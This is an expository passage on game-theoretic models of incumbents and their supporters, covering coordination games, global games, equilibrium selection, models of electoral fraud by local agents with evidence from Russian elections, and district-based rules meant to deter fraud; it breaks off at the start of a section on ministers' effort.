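# Incumbents, supporters and re-election: electoral games with more than one equilibrium

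## The coordination problem between an incumbent and its supporters

An incumbent is the person, party or government that holds office and wants to keep it. Incumbents depend on supporters: voters who turn out, ministers who do the work, officials who carry out orders, and local agents who bring in a district's votes. Supporters give up time or money, or risk trouble if the other side wins, and many are rewarded only if the incumbent stays in office. Each supporter has to guess whether the incumbent will last, but the incumbent's chances depend on what the supporters guess. An incumbent with the same record and equally strong opponents can therefore survive if its supporters all expect it to and help, or fall if they all expect it to fall and withhold their help.

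Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, offers tools for this problem, but no single model in the literature is named after it. Economists and political scientists have written separate but related models about election agents, ministers, towns, voters and protesters. We can compare these models by asking who has to coordinate, on what, and what selects the outcome when more than one is possible. It also helps to compare them with a game small enough to work out by hand.

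### Players, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and payoffs, which measure how much each player likes each possible result. A strategy is a player's plan of action. In a game with a single move, it is just the action the player chooses. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what that player expects the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, that are all best responses to each other, so no player gains by deviating alone.

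Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) gives the basic reason for taking equilibria seriously. If all the players believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one of them would want to depart from it, so the prediction would fail once it was widely believed. This argument leaves only one possible prediction when a game has a single equilibrium, but it gives no way to choose among them when there are several.

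### The backing game

The following game is an illustration, not a published result. A large number of supporters each decide, simultaneously, whether to back the incumbent. Backing costs c. If at least a share T of the supporters back the incumbent, it survives and each backer receives w, which might be a job, a contract or protection. If fewer do, it falls and the backers have wasted their cost. With w = 4 and c = 1, a single supporter faces these payoffs:

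| | Incumbent survives | Incumbent falls |
|---|---|---|
| Back | 4 − 1 = 3 | −1 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

T measures how much help the incumbent needs, so a weak incumbent has a high T. Suppose T lies strictly between 0 and 1 and everyone knows its value.

Suppose each supporter expects all the others to back the incumbent. The incumbent will then survive, so backing yields 3, staying out yields 0, and each supporter backs. "All back" is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose each expects all the others to stay out. One supporter among a great many cannot lift the share of backers to T, so a lone backer would lose 1, and each supporter stays out. "None back" is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. Both equilibria exist whenever T is above 0 and no greater than 1, so an incumbent that needs only 5% of its supporters can fall, and one that needs 95% of them can survive. The outcome is certain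 only outside this range. The incumbent survives without any help if T is zero or less, and falls even with unanimous support if T is above 1.

If a supporter believes the incumbent will survive with probability p, her expected payoff from backing is 4p − 1, which is positive when p exceeds 1/4. This threshold is c/w, the cost of backing divided by the prize.

In a coordination game, the payoff from an action rises when more of the other players take it. Tyson and Smith (2018), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, give a regime's adherents this kind of payoff: a prize for supporting a regime that survives, a loss for supporting one that fails, and zero for deserting. (These are the payoffs in the table divided by 4.) Their model also has opponents, who choose whether to rebel, and the regime survives if its own capacity plus its adherents' support outweighs the rebellion.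 They find that a regime's strength is partly self-fulfilling. When adherents think it would fail in a wide range of circumstances, fewer support it, which makes it weaker.

Supporters can keep an incumbent in office even if every one of them would rather see it gone. Suppose its survival lowers every supporter's payoff by 5 through bad policy, whether he backed it or not. If all back the incumbent, each ends up with 3 − 5 = −2, compared with 0 if none do. But no single supporter can change the result, so his choice doesn't affect whether he loses the 5. His best responses are therefore unchanged, and "all back" is still an equilibrium.

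### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe any failure to act together as a prisoner's dilemma, and for incumbents the difference matters. Myerson sets two games side by side, each with two players who can be friendly or aggressive:

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both friendly | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |
| Player 1 friendly, player 2 aggressive | 0, 40 | 0, 50 |
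| Player 1 aggressive, player 2 friendly | 40, 0 | 50, 0 |
| Both aggressive | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by being aggressive whatever the other player does (50 against 30 if the other is friendly, 20 against 0 if the other is aggressive). Mutual aggression is therefore the only equilibrium, and no change in expectations can shift it. In the coordination game, each player does best by matching the other, so mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria. The players can escape mutual aggression if each comes to expect the other to be friendly.

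The backing game would become a prisoner's dilemma if every supporter received the 4 when the incumbent survived, including those who stayed out. Staying out would then save 1 in every circumstance, so nobody would back the incumbent, although all would be better off if everybody did. The original is a coordination game because only backers receive the prize. The incumbent may therefore need only to change what supporters believe about each other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would have to change what they earn.

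### Three sources of multiplicity

There can be several equilibria even with only one supporter. In the backing game, supporters have to guess what other supporters will do, and election agents who commit fraud only if they expect the incumbent to win have to guess about one another in the same way. But an incumbent and a supporter may also have to guess about each other. Suppose, for illustration, that the incumbent needs a single supporter but must also campaign, which lowers its payoff by 1, while holding office raises it by 10. The incumbent survives only if it campaigns and the supporter backs it. If each expects the other to make the effort, both do, and the incumbent earns 9 and the supporter 3. If each expects the other to do nothing, neither makes the effort, because doing so would bring a payoff of −1. Both outcomes are equilibria. Ministers who work hard only if they expect the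 government to last face a problem of this type.

Indifference can also produce many equilibria, but for a different reason. A voter who thinks that the incumbent and challenger would govern equally well from now on loses nothing by choosing either, so any rule for choosing is a best response. One such rule is to re-elect only above some performance standard, the level of results below which voters remove the incumbent, and many such standards can be equilibria. There is some reason to distrust them. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, considers a person who would act justly only because she was otherwise indifferent, and calls such indifference a fragile basis for behaviour. The same is true of voters. In the backing game, a supporter who leaves the "all back" equilibrium gives up 3, and one who leaves "none back" loses 1. An indifferent voter loses nothing by ignoring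 the agreed standard, so the slightest preference between the candidates is enough to make her abandon it.

### Focal points and payoff dominance

Equilibrium selection is whatever makes players arrive at one equilibrium when several exist. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that anything that draws everyone's attention to one equilibrium, called a focal point, can lead them to expect it and therefore play it.

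Myerson gives an example of a focal point that is partly political. Players wearing name tags sit in a circle, and each writes down one name. If all the names match, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200; otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone walks in and puts a shiny crown on one player's head. The payoffs have not changed, but everyone now has a reason to expect the others to write that player's name, and so a reason to write it too. In a culture where leaders carry a staff, a staff would have this effect and a crown might not. A focal point can steer people only towards an outcome that is already an equilibrium. If each player instead earned $100 every time his own name came up, all of them would write their own names, even with the crown.

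Myerson describes the possession of high office as a focal equilibrium. Other people could hold the office, but everyone wants to recognise the official whom everyone else recognises. If that is right, being in office gives an incumbent an advantage in attracting backers, whatever its record. This explanation assumes a good deal of shared understanding. Tyson and Smith object that focal points apply poorly when people are unsure how others read the situation, which they consider normal during political instability.

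A simpler criterion is payoff dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is at least as good for every player and better for someone, and players who could agree on an equilibrium would presumably choose that one. In the backing game, "all back" is payoff-dominant, with a payoff of 3 against 0. This is true at both T = 0.01 and T = 0.99, so the criterion can't explain why weak incumbents lose their supporters more often than strong ones. Myerson raises a more general objection with an example of two islands whose people play the coordination game above every day. People are friendly on the rich island and aggressive on the poor one because that is what each culture has taught them to expect. Anyone on the poor island who played friendly would cut his own payoff from 20 to 0, so the aggressive equilibrium can persist there even though a theorist using payoff dominance would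 always predict the friendly one.

### Risk dominance and the uniform belief

Risk dominance selects the equilibrium whose actions are safer when players are unsure what others will do. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined it, compared what players lose by deviating from each equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. In Myerson's coordination game, friendliness then has an expected payoff of 25 and aggression 30, so mutual aggression is risk-dominant although mutual friendliness is payoff-dominant.

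The best justification for a 50–50 belief comes from global games, which are coordination games in which each player sees a slightly different private signal of the situation. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied two-player, two-action games in which players rule out dominated strategies step by step, a dominated strategy being one that does worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do. They proved that the players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium when the errors in their signals become very small. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, extended the reasoning to large populations, and their argument also applies to the backing game.

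Suppose supporters no longer know T. Each sees a private signal x = T + σε, where ε is a random error drawn separately for each supporter from the same distribution, and σ sets the size of the errors. Before seeing their signals, supporters consider every value of T equally likely.

1. A supporter whose signal is far below 0 is almost sure that the incumbent needs no help, and backs it whatever others do. One whose signal is far above 1 stays out whatever others do.
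2. A supporter with a slightly less extreme low signal knows that people with still lower signals will back, so she backs as well, and the reasoning spreads upwards from signal to signal. The reluctance to back spreads downwards from the high signals in the same way. The two meet at a single cutoff k: supporters with signals below k back, and those above it stay out.
3. Now take the supporter whose signal is exactly k. The backers are the people with lower signals than hers. What share of the population is that? It depends only on her own error. If her error is unusually high, most people have lower signals; if it is unusually low, few do. Since her signal gives her no clue about where her error ranks among everyone else's, every rank is equally likely, and so is every share of backers between 0 and 1.
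4. If every share is equally likely, the chance that the share reaches T is 1 − T. When errors are small she knows T almost exactly, so her expected payoff from backing is (1 − T)w − c.

Backing is therefore worthwhile if (1 − T)w exceeds c, that is, if T is below 1 − c/w. With w = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is T = 0.75. At T = 0.6 the marginal calculation gives 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 0.6, so supporters back the incumbent. At T = 0.9 it gives 0.1 × 4 − 1 = −0.6, so they stay out. The game now has one equilibrium instead of two, and which one it is depends on how much help the incumbent needs.

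Morris and Shin call the uniform belief "Laplacian", after Pierre-Simon Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. The belief is wrong away from the cutoff, because a supporter with a very low signal should expect most others to back the incumbent. It still leads her to the right action, so a person can act as the theory predicts without following the chain of reasoning in the second step. With two players, the uniform belief is the 50–50 belief of risk dominance.

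The number of supporters matters when the incumbent needs all of them. Whether there are two supporters or five, the cost and the prize are the same, and backing the incumbent breaks even when the chance that all the others do so is 1/4. That chance is 1/2 with two supporters, so each backs the incumbent, but only 1/5 with five, so each stays out.

### What the cutoff explains, and when it fails

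When T is common knowledge, making the incumbent more generous by raising w from 4 to 10 leaves both equilibria in place. With private signals, the same increase moves the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.9, so some incumbents that would have fallen survive. In Tyson and Smith's larger model, better rewards for insiders likewise widen the range of circumstances in which the regime survives. Harsher repression also widens this range, partly indirectly, because it deters opponents and adherents are more willing to support the regime when they expect a smaller rebellion.

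With this cutoff, no supporters back the incumbent when T is between 0.75 and 1, even though all would gain if all did. Morris and Shin point out the same gap in their investment game. Tyson and Smith take two terms for such outcomes from the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita. A coordination trap is a bad equilibrium that people play although a better one exists, as when no one backs the incumbent at a commonly known T of 0.5. A coordination failure comes from uncertainty about what others will do and can occur even where there is only one equilibrium, as when no one backs the incumbent at T = 0.9 with private signals. A speech that changed everyone's expectations at once could end the trap, but ending the failure would take a larger prize, a smaller cost, or information that all supporters share.

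However, the equilibrium is unique only while people's private signals are precise enough relative to the information everyone shares. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) derives the condition for a mirror image of the backing game, in which citizens bear a cost to attack a regime and gain only if enough others attack. (With very precise private signals and a prize of 1, the cutoff is 1 minus the cost, so a cost of 1/4 again gives 0.75.) Precision is one divided by the variance, so a more accurate signal has a higher precision. With normally distributed errors, the equilibrium is unique for every possible content of the shared information if and only if the precision of private signals is at least α²/(2π), where α is the precision of the shared information. If α is 10, private precision must be at least about 16, and if α doubles, that minimum quadruples.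 Below that threshold, there can again be two stable equilibria. Tyson and Smith conclude that better public information helps forecasters predict political crises only up to a point. After that, the outcome depends on which equilibrium people select, and forecasters can't determine that from any amount of data about the regime's condition.

An incumbent's survival gives everyone information about its strength. In a model by Angeletos and colleagues, citizens can attack repeatedly, and everyone learns from each failed attack that the regime is not too weak. There is then always an equilibrium with no further attacks. As new private information arrives, there can also be equilibria in which attacks resume, but the regime's underlying strength does not determine when. The incumbent's actions can also be informative. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change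 Game*, studies a policymaker who can intervene early to make an attack less attractive. People interpret the intervention as a signal. When citizens' own information is fairly imprecise, this signalling helps a policymaker in a strong position and hurts one in a weak position.

### Restrictions on memory and on group deviations

We have assumed so far that supporters meet only once. If they meet every year, they can base their behaviour on what happened in earlier years, and the number of equilibria grows quickly. Myerson shows this by having players play his two games in sequence, first the prisoner's dilemma and then the coordination game. Both players are friendly in the first game because each expects any aggression to lead to the bad equilibrium in the second. An aggressor would gain 20 in the first game but lose 30 in the second.

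A Markov equilibrium, in which behaviour depends only on the current state and not on the rest of the history, excludes this, because in Myerson's example the first round does not change the payoffs of the second. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, defend the restriction partly on practical grounds, because it reduces the number of equilibria, and partly on principle, because it describes the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality and treats bygones as bygones. They also report an objection from Ariel Rubinstein. If everyone believed that someone followed the simple strategy "always ask for half", they would still expect him to ask for 50% after he had demanded 60% seventeen times in a row. In politics, the restriction means that supporters cannot punish a broken promise that has no continuing effect on their payoffs. It also leaves more than one equilibrium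 in the backing game, since "all back, every year" and "none back, every year" are both Markov equilibria if supporters play the game every year.

In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by deviating alone, but supporters sometimes deviate in groups. In a strong Nash equilibrium no group of players can deviate together and all gain. "All back" meets this condition, but "none back" does not, because all the supporters could switch together and each gain 3. The prisoner's dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium, since its only Nash equilibrium is mutual aggression and both players would gain by turning friendly together.

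Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a milder test for people who can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements. As Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain it, a coalition-proof equilibrium has to resist only those group deviations that are themselves stable, meaning that no smaller group inside the coalition would want to break away in turn. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pact to be friendly would not hold, since each player would then do better by turning aggressive, so mutual aggression is coalition-proof. The pact to back the incumbent would hold, so "all back" also passes the milder test and "none back" does not.

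Coalition-proofness and the global-game answer therefore conflict when T is 0.9, and which one applies depends on whether supporters can talk to each other. A cabinet can agree to stand by its leader, but thousands of officials who each have a private impression of how things are going probably cannot. The conflict reverses if supporters dislike the incumbent, as in the variant where each of them loses 5 if it survives. Supporters who could talk would then agree to stay out and gain 2 each, while those who could not would still back the incumbent whenever T was below 0.75, because the loss of 5 would not affect their decisions.

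Talk has this effect only if it is believable. Morris and Shin consider two investors who can tell each other what signals they have seen. If neither benefits from the other's investment in itself, honest announcements can produce the efficient outcome. But if each does benefit, each wants the other to invest even when he does not plan to invest himself, and no fully honest equilibrium achieves that outcome. Supporters who gain when others back the incumbent have the same motive to exaggerate its chances.

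## Election agents who commit fraud only if they expect the incumbent to win

Incumbents seldom commit electoral fraud themselves. Party workers, polling officials and local bosses stuff the ballot boxes or alter the counts, each in one small area, and they expect a reward that the incumbent will deliver only after winning. Their decision is therefore much like that of the supporters in the backing game. Rundlett and Svolik (2016), in *Deliver the Vote! Micromotives and Macrobehavior in Electoral Fraud*, built a model on this observation to explain why popular incumbents often preside over fraud they did not need, and why fraud sometimes fails to save unpopular ones.

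### The agents' payoffs

The incumbent's popularity, θ, is the share of the national vote it would win without fraud. Each agent works in one precinct, the area around a single polling station, and chooses whether to add F to the incumbent's vote share there. If a share φ of the agents cheat, the incumbent's reported national share is θ + φF, and it wins if this reaches 1/2. The incumbent sees the reported votes but not the fraud, so after a victory it pays each agent w times its reported share in her precinct, including any fraudulent votes. After a defeat it pays nothing, and each agent who cheated suffers a penalty of cF, such as prosecution under the new government.

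| | Incumbent wins | Incumbent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Commit fraud | w × (honest share + F) | −cF |
| Refrain | w × honest share | 0 |

An agent earns the same money from honest votes whether or not she cheats, so her decision depends only on the difference between the two rows. She gains wF by cheating if the incumbent wins, but she loses cF if the incumbent is defeated.

Suppose everyone knows θ, and F = 0.2. If θ is above 0.5, the incumbent wins without help, and every agent cheats because the reward is certain. If θ is below 0.3, the incumbent loses even when every agent cheats, so none of them does. Between 1/2 − F and 1/2, here 0.3 and 0.5, universal fraud and no fraud are both equilibria. At θ = 0.4, if every agent cheats, the incumbent wins with a reported share of 0.6, and an agent who refrained would give up 0.2w. If nobody cheats, the incumbent loses with 0.4, and an agent who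 cheated alone would lose 0.2c.

### The winning threshold with private signals

On election day, agents know much more about their own precinct than about the country as a whole. In the model, honest support in each precinct differs from θ by a random amount of at most ε in either direction, and each agent sees only her own precinct's figure. Before seeing it, she considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent who sees high support infers that the incumbent is probably popular elsewhere too, so agents cheat if their precinct's support is above some cutoff.

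1. An agent exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so her chance of victory times wF equals her chance of defeat times cF. This requires a probability of defeat of w/(c + w).
2. By the uniform-belief argument, she considers every share of cheating agents between 0 and 1 equally likely. The incumbent loses if that share is smaller than the share cheating at the winning threshold, so the share at the threshold must also be w/(c + w).
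3. At the threshold, fraud brings the incumbent to exactly half the vote, so θ + F × w/(c + w) = 1/2.

The incumbent therefore wins if its popularity is at least

θ* = 1/2 − Fw/(c + w).

With w = 3 and c = 1, the share cheating at the threshold is 0.75, the same as the cutoff in the backing game, which had the same stakes. A larger reward lowers the threshold, but each further increase has a smaller effect. With F = 0.2 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.40 for a reward of 1, 0.35 for a reward of 3 and 0.32 for a reward of 9. No reward can lower it to 0.30, although the incumbent would win at that level if every agent cheated.

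### Why the incumbent gets too much fraud or too little

Rundlett and Svolik illustrate the model with c = 1, F = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and b = 70, where b is the value of holding office to the incumbent. Gieczewski, Rundlett and colleagues (2024) recalculated the results in a corrigendum with the same title, and found that the incumbent does best by offering agents a reward of 3.62. With that reward, the incumbent wins if its popularity is at least 0.34, and agents cheat if support in their own precinct is at least 0.29. At the lowest popularity that wins, 78% of agents cheat.

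The corrected thresholds also allow us to compare the fraud the incumbent needs with the fraud it gets:

| Popularity | Share of agents needed to win | Share of agents who cheat | Reported vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | more than all | 32% | 31% |
| 0.32 | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 0.34 | 78% | 78% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.55 | none | 100% | 75% |

An incumbent with 32% support could win if nine in ten agents cheated, but only two-thirds do, because too many expect a defeat. At 40%, half the agents would be enough, and every agent cheats. At 55%, the incumbent would win an honest election, but agents find cheating most attractive then, because they are rewarded for adding votes to a winner even if the votes aren't needed, and they run no risk of backing a loser.

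The incumbent can't correct this by telling agents to stop once it has enough votes, because it does not observe the fraud and nobody knows the national total while the agents are deciding. It can adjust the general rate of reward before the election, but if the rate is high enough to get agents to commit fraud when the incumbent is weak, the incumbent also ends up rewarding fraud when it is strong.

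The herding is more abrupt when precincts closely resemble one another. In the *Supplementary Appendix for "Deliver the Vote!"*, Rundlett and Svolik analyse a version with normally distributed popularity and signals. When signals are very precise, a fall in popularity from just above the threshold to just below it turns a bare victory into a defeat by a margin of about F, because nearly all the agents stop cheating at once. This version also has a condition that guarantees a unique equilibrium, similar to the one Angeletos and colleagues derived for attacks on a regime. With F = 0.2, the condition is that the spread of the agents' signals is at most 4.84 times the spread of the expectations everyone shared before the election. Rundlett and Svolik think any realistic election meets this condition, since an official watching her own precinct on polling day should know more than she did beforehand.

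### Rewards paid only on victory

The agents have to guess what other agents will do only because the incumbent rewards them after a victory and not after a defeat. If the incumbent could pay for every reported vote whatever the result, fraud would bring an agent wF after a victory and (w − c)F after a defeat. Any reward above c would make cheating worthwhile in both cases, so with c = 1 a reward of 1.01 would induce every agent to cheat. The incumbent would win with popularity as low as 0.30, for less than a third of the 3.62 it pays in the example.

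Incumbents do not usually have this option, because the usual rewards are jobs, contracts and protection, which a defeated government no longer controls. An incumbent could pay cash beforehand, but an agent who already has the money has no reason to take risks for it. If payment came after the count, agents would have to trust a politician who had just lost office and had no further use for them. An incumbent with a private fortune or a durable party organisation might manage to reward agents even after a defeat, and the model implies that such an incumbent would find fraud much easier to organise.

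Rundlett and Svolik's model is not entirely consistent about the agents' reward. Agents receive it only if the incumbent wins, but the incumbent calculates the best reward as if it had to pay whether it wins or loses. This makes fraud look somewhat more expensive to the incumbent than it would be. The effect is modest in the example, where about 11% of the expected expense comes from elections the incumbent loses.

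### What the corrigendum changed

The incumbent chooses w by weighing a better chance of winning office against the cost of the rewards. To calculate that cost, Rundlett and Svolik estimated the average share of agents who cheat across all levels of popularity, using a formula that is correct only near the cutoff. The formula gives shares far above 100% when the incumbent is very popular and negative shares when the incumbent is very unpopular. At the reward given in the original article, it puts the average share at 150% instead of 70%. This overstated the cost, so the best reward came out too low. With the numbers in the example, the original formula gives a reward of 3 and a winning threshold of 0.35, but the correct figures are 3.62 and 0.34.

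The correction changes the numbers only a little, but it reverses one conclusion. The original formula implied that fraud always increases with ε, the differences between precincts, and almost disappears when precincts are nearly identical. In the corrected model, greater differences reduce fraud once the office rent is large enough. In the example, the reversal happens at a rent of 6.2, and the rent is 70. If ε falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the reward falls from 3 to about 2 under the original formula but rises slightly, from 3.62 to 3.67, under the correct one, so near-identical precincts do not by themselves prevent fraud.

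The corrigendum also withdraws the original claim that a larger F, which lets each agent deliver more votes, always lowers the winning threshold. Once the incumbent's choice of reward is calculated correctly, the direction of the overall effect is ambiguous. The corrigendum corrects two extensions as well. In one, the incumbent starts with an estimate of its own popularity and offers smaller rewards when that estimate is less certain.

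The error does not affect the agents' side of the model. The formulas for the winning threshold and the agents' cutoff are correct for any given w, so the herding and the mismatch between needed and actual fraud remain. Gieczewski and colleagues also say that the error does not affect the article's empirical analysis, which tests a prediction about where agents cheat and does not use the optimal reward.

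### Evidence from Russian precincts

The model predicts more fraud where the incumbent is genuinely popular, because agents there are more confident that it will win. This is surprising, since one might expect fraud mainly where the incumbent is short of votes. Rundlett and Svolik tested the prediction on precinct results from Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011 and presidential election of March 2012, each with more than 90,000 precincts.

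Researchers looked for signs that officials had fraudulently rounded Vladimir Putin's vote share up to a multiple of five. They rounded his share in each precinct to the nearest half a percentage point and kept the last two digits, so that both 65.0% and 75.0% became 5.0. In an honest count, neighbouring endings should be about equally common. They measured departures from this with the G² statistic, which for a group of five endings exceeds about 9.5 by chance only one time in twenty. The statistic was 75.0 for the group around 0.0 and 38.3 for the group around 5.0. When they removed the endings 0.0 and 5.0 themselves, it fell to 2.6 and 2.8, well within the range of chance, which showed that the departure came from an excess of round numbers.

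The 2011 results for United Russia, the governing party, were less clear-cut. The two statistics were 32.6 and 60.8. Removing 5.0 reduced the second to 3.2, but removing 0.0 reduced the first only to 13.4, which would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. Round numbers therefore do not explain all the irregularity in that election.

To test the prediction, Rundlett and Svolik fitted a smooth curve to each candidate's whole distribution of precinct results and measured how far the actual numbers of precincts departed from it. They used the other candidates' departures as a benchmark for what is normal. Putin was the only candidate whose departures fell on multiples of five and grew with his vote share, and this held when they halved or doubled the amount of smoothing. United Russia's departures also grew with its vote share, and this relationship was statistically significant at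 the 1% level. For the other parties, the relationship was negative.

This is good evidence that officials altered results in the incumbent's favour, and did so more in precincts reporting large majorities, but it is weaker evidence for the model's explanation. Genuine support is unobservable, so the test has to use reported support, which already includes the fraud. Precincts where officials added many votes will report high shares whatever the officials' motives. Regions also differed greatly, with United Russia's official share in 2011 at 99.5% in Chechnya, 91.6% in Dagestan and 29.5% in Yaroslavl. Officials in Chechnya may well have been more confident of a national victory than those in Yaroslavl, but they also worked under a very different regional government. Skovoroda and Lankina (2016), in *Fabricating Votes for Putin*, point out that Rundlett and Svolik did not examine regional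 influences on fraud or check whether it came from a handful of regions. Rundlett and Svolik themselves call the support for their model preliminary.

It is also unclear how the agents cheated. Putin's share rose with turnout, and average turnout jumped in precincts where his share ended in 0.0 or 5.0, which suggests ballot stuffing. Apart from a spike near 100%, however, the irregularities in turnout did not grow with turnout, and Rundlett and Svolik take this as a sign that officials mainly moved votes from other candidates. The irregularities in Putin's results seem to support this, because they disappear when his votes are added to those of Gennady Zyuganov, the Communist runner-up. But they also disappear when his votes are added to those of Sergey Mironov, who came last, once Mironov's share is scaled up to Zyuganov's level. Rundlett and Svolik were fairly sure that nobody had stolen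 from Mironov, so they concluded that the Zyuganov result proved little. Skovoroda and Lankina, using a different digit test, found signs that officials had systematically miscounted Mironov's votes, so this check is also open to dispute. The model does not depend on the method of fraud, as long as it adds F to the reported share.

### An electoral rule that makes agents doubt one another

If agents cheat only when they expect enough others to cheat, an electoral rule that makes them less sure of this should reduce fraud. German Gieczewski and Mehdi Shadmehr, who found the error in the original article, develop this idea in *Fraud-proofing Beyond Election Monitors*, listed as a working paper in Gieczewski's 2024 CV. Their rule divides the country into many near-identical districts. The incumbent wins a district with a simple majority of its votes but needs to win a super-majority of districts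 to stay in office.

The model has one agent per district, who can add any number of votes at a cost proportional to that number. The incumbent pays agents only if it wins the election. Its best scheme is to pay a fixed bonus k for each district won and nothing for the others, since votes beyond those needed to win a district do not help it. An agent will therefore add either just enough votes to carry her district or none. She cheats if the bonus, multiplied by her chance of collecting it, covers the cost of making up the shortfall.

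Let q be the share of districts the incumbent must carry to win. By the uniform-belief argument again, the agent at the cutoff puts the chance of victory at 1 − q. A bonus of 10 is therefore worth 5 to her if q is 50%, 2 if q is 80%, and only 0.5 if q is 95%. The higher q is, the less each agent responds to a given bonus. But the incumbent has to pay the full bonus whenever it wins, including in elections it would have won honestly, so if q is high enough, its best choice is to offer nothing.

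When districts are nearly identical, a super-majority rule does not remove popular incumbents. An incumbent with 52% support nationally has close to 52% in every district and carries almost all of them, while one with 48% carries almost none. Without fraud, requiring 80% of the districts therefore gives the same result as requiring 50%.

### The example with an 80% district requirement

Gieczewski and Shadmehr measure popularity on a scale where 0 is half the vote. Let d be the popularity the incumbent needs in a district, so d = 0 means a simple majority, and let h be the incumbent's highest possible popularity. Suppose one unit of fraud lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and all levels of popularity are equally likely.

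When districts are almost identical, the incumbent wins if its popularity exceeds d − (1 − q)k. Its chance of victory is then proportional to h − d + (1 − q)k, and a victory is worth b − k after the bonuses. The product of the two is largest at

k = ½ × [b − (h − d)/(1 − q)],

or at k = 0 if this is negative. With simple majorities in the districts, the incumbent offers no bonus if b is at most h/(1 − q). With h = 1, requiring half the districts prevents fraud for office rents up to 2, requiring 80% prevents it up to 5, and requiring 90% prevents it up to 10. (These rents are on a different scale from the 70 in Rundlett and Svolik's example.) For any finite rent, some requirement below 100% is enough, but it approaches 100% as the rent grows.

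Gieczewski and Shadmehr use an 80% requirement to show how a similar-looking rule can fail. Suppose the incumbent must win half the votes in 80% of the districts. The designer might worry that this amounts to only 40% of all votes and raise the threshold in each district to 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. On the popularity scale, this makes d about 0.26. If b is at most 3.7, the incumbent offers no bonus, but it loses whenever its support is between 50% and 62.5%, even though most voters want it. If b is above 3.7, it pays for fraud, and if b is above 6.3, it can win with minority support.

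A higher bar inside the districts encourages fraud because it makes honest victories rarer. The incumbent has to pay the bonus after those as well, so the fewer there are, the less it sacrifices by promising one. The following figures apply the formulas to four rules, as an illustration. Each entry is the genuine national support the incumbent needs to win:

| Rule | Office rent 3 | Office rent 5 | Office rent 10 |
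|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of districts, 50% of votes in each | 38% | 18% | 2% |
| 80% of districts, 62.5% of votes in each | 62.5% | 56% | 32% |
| 80% of districts, 50% of votes in each | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 90% of districts, 50% of votes in each | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The absurd 2% figure comes from letting an agent add unlimited votes at a constant cost. The comparison between rows is more informative. An 80% requirement with simple majorities works perfectly at a rent of 5 but fails badly at a rent of 10, so a designer who underestimates the value of office may get a lot of fraud.

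### Limits of the design result

Near-identical districts are the hardest condition to satisfy. If the opposition has a safe majority in a quarter of the districts, an incumbent can't win 80% of them honestly, however popular it is elsewhere. Official results in the Russian regions ranged from 29.5% to 99.5%, so the regions differ widely even if we allow for a great deal of fraud. Gieczewski and Shadmehr acknowledge that they leave out differences between districts, both in popularity and in the cost of cheating. In their reworking of Rundlett and Svolik's model, fraud under a national popular vote with a high office rent falls when districts differ more. That would favour drawing districts to be unlike one another, but Gieczewski and Shadmehr note that this could create enclaves and may be neither feasible nor desirable.

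They list other limits too. In their model, the incumbent can reward an agent only according to the result in that agent's district. They do not rule out that a scheme that also considered results elsewhere might restore the agents' confidence. The design also requires dividing a large population into many small districts, which they see as in tension with James Madison's argument in *Federalist* No. 10 for the advantages of a large electorate. Even a fairly small district probably needs more than one agent, so agents would have to coordinate within districts as well as between them.

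The model also includes agents only for the incumbent. If the incumbent needs 90% of the districts to win, a challenger can defeat it by taking slightly more than 10%, so a challenger with its own agents would have to coordinate far fewer of them. Such a rule would therefore discourage fraud by the incumbent's agents but make it easier for the challenger's.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Electoral College and Election Fraud*, also argue that dividing an election into districts can reduce fraud, but for a different reason. Under a national popular vote, parties gain by adding votes in the states they control, where the courts and local offices are on their side. Under a US-style electoral college, extra votes in a safe state are useless, so parties have more reason to cheat in closely fought states, where divided local government makes fraud harder and riskier. The argument depends on this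 difference between strongholds and contested states, so it does not require the districts to be alike.

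## Ministers who work hard only if they expect the government to last

*Dynamic Government Performance* (Dewan and Myatt, 2012) studies how ministers' expectations affect their work. Like agents deciding whether to commit fraud, ministers do better if they support the side that wins. But an agent acts once, on a single day, knowing little about the rest of the country, while ministers serve for years and all read the same opinion polls. Ministers work harder when their jobs are worth keeping, and a job is worth more in a government that will last. Their hard work makes the government more popular, which keeps it in office. Ministers are therefore both the government's supporters and, together, the incumbent.

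### The minister's choice

The model has many ministers. At every moment, each decides how much effort to put into her job and how much into private interests, such as preparing for a later career or building a following in the party. Effort is unpleasant, but it reduces the chance of errors and scandals that force ministers to resign. A minister who has to resign receives nothing further, while one still in post when the government falls receives a terminal payoff, which represents her next career.

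Dewan and Myatt's main example has two levels of effort:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's payoff per unit of time | 7 | 4 |
| Rate of forced resignation | 2 | 1 |
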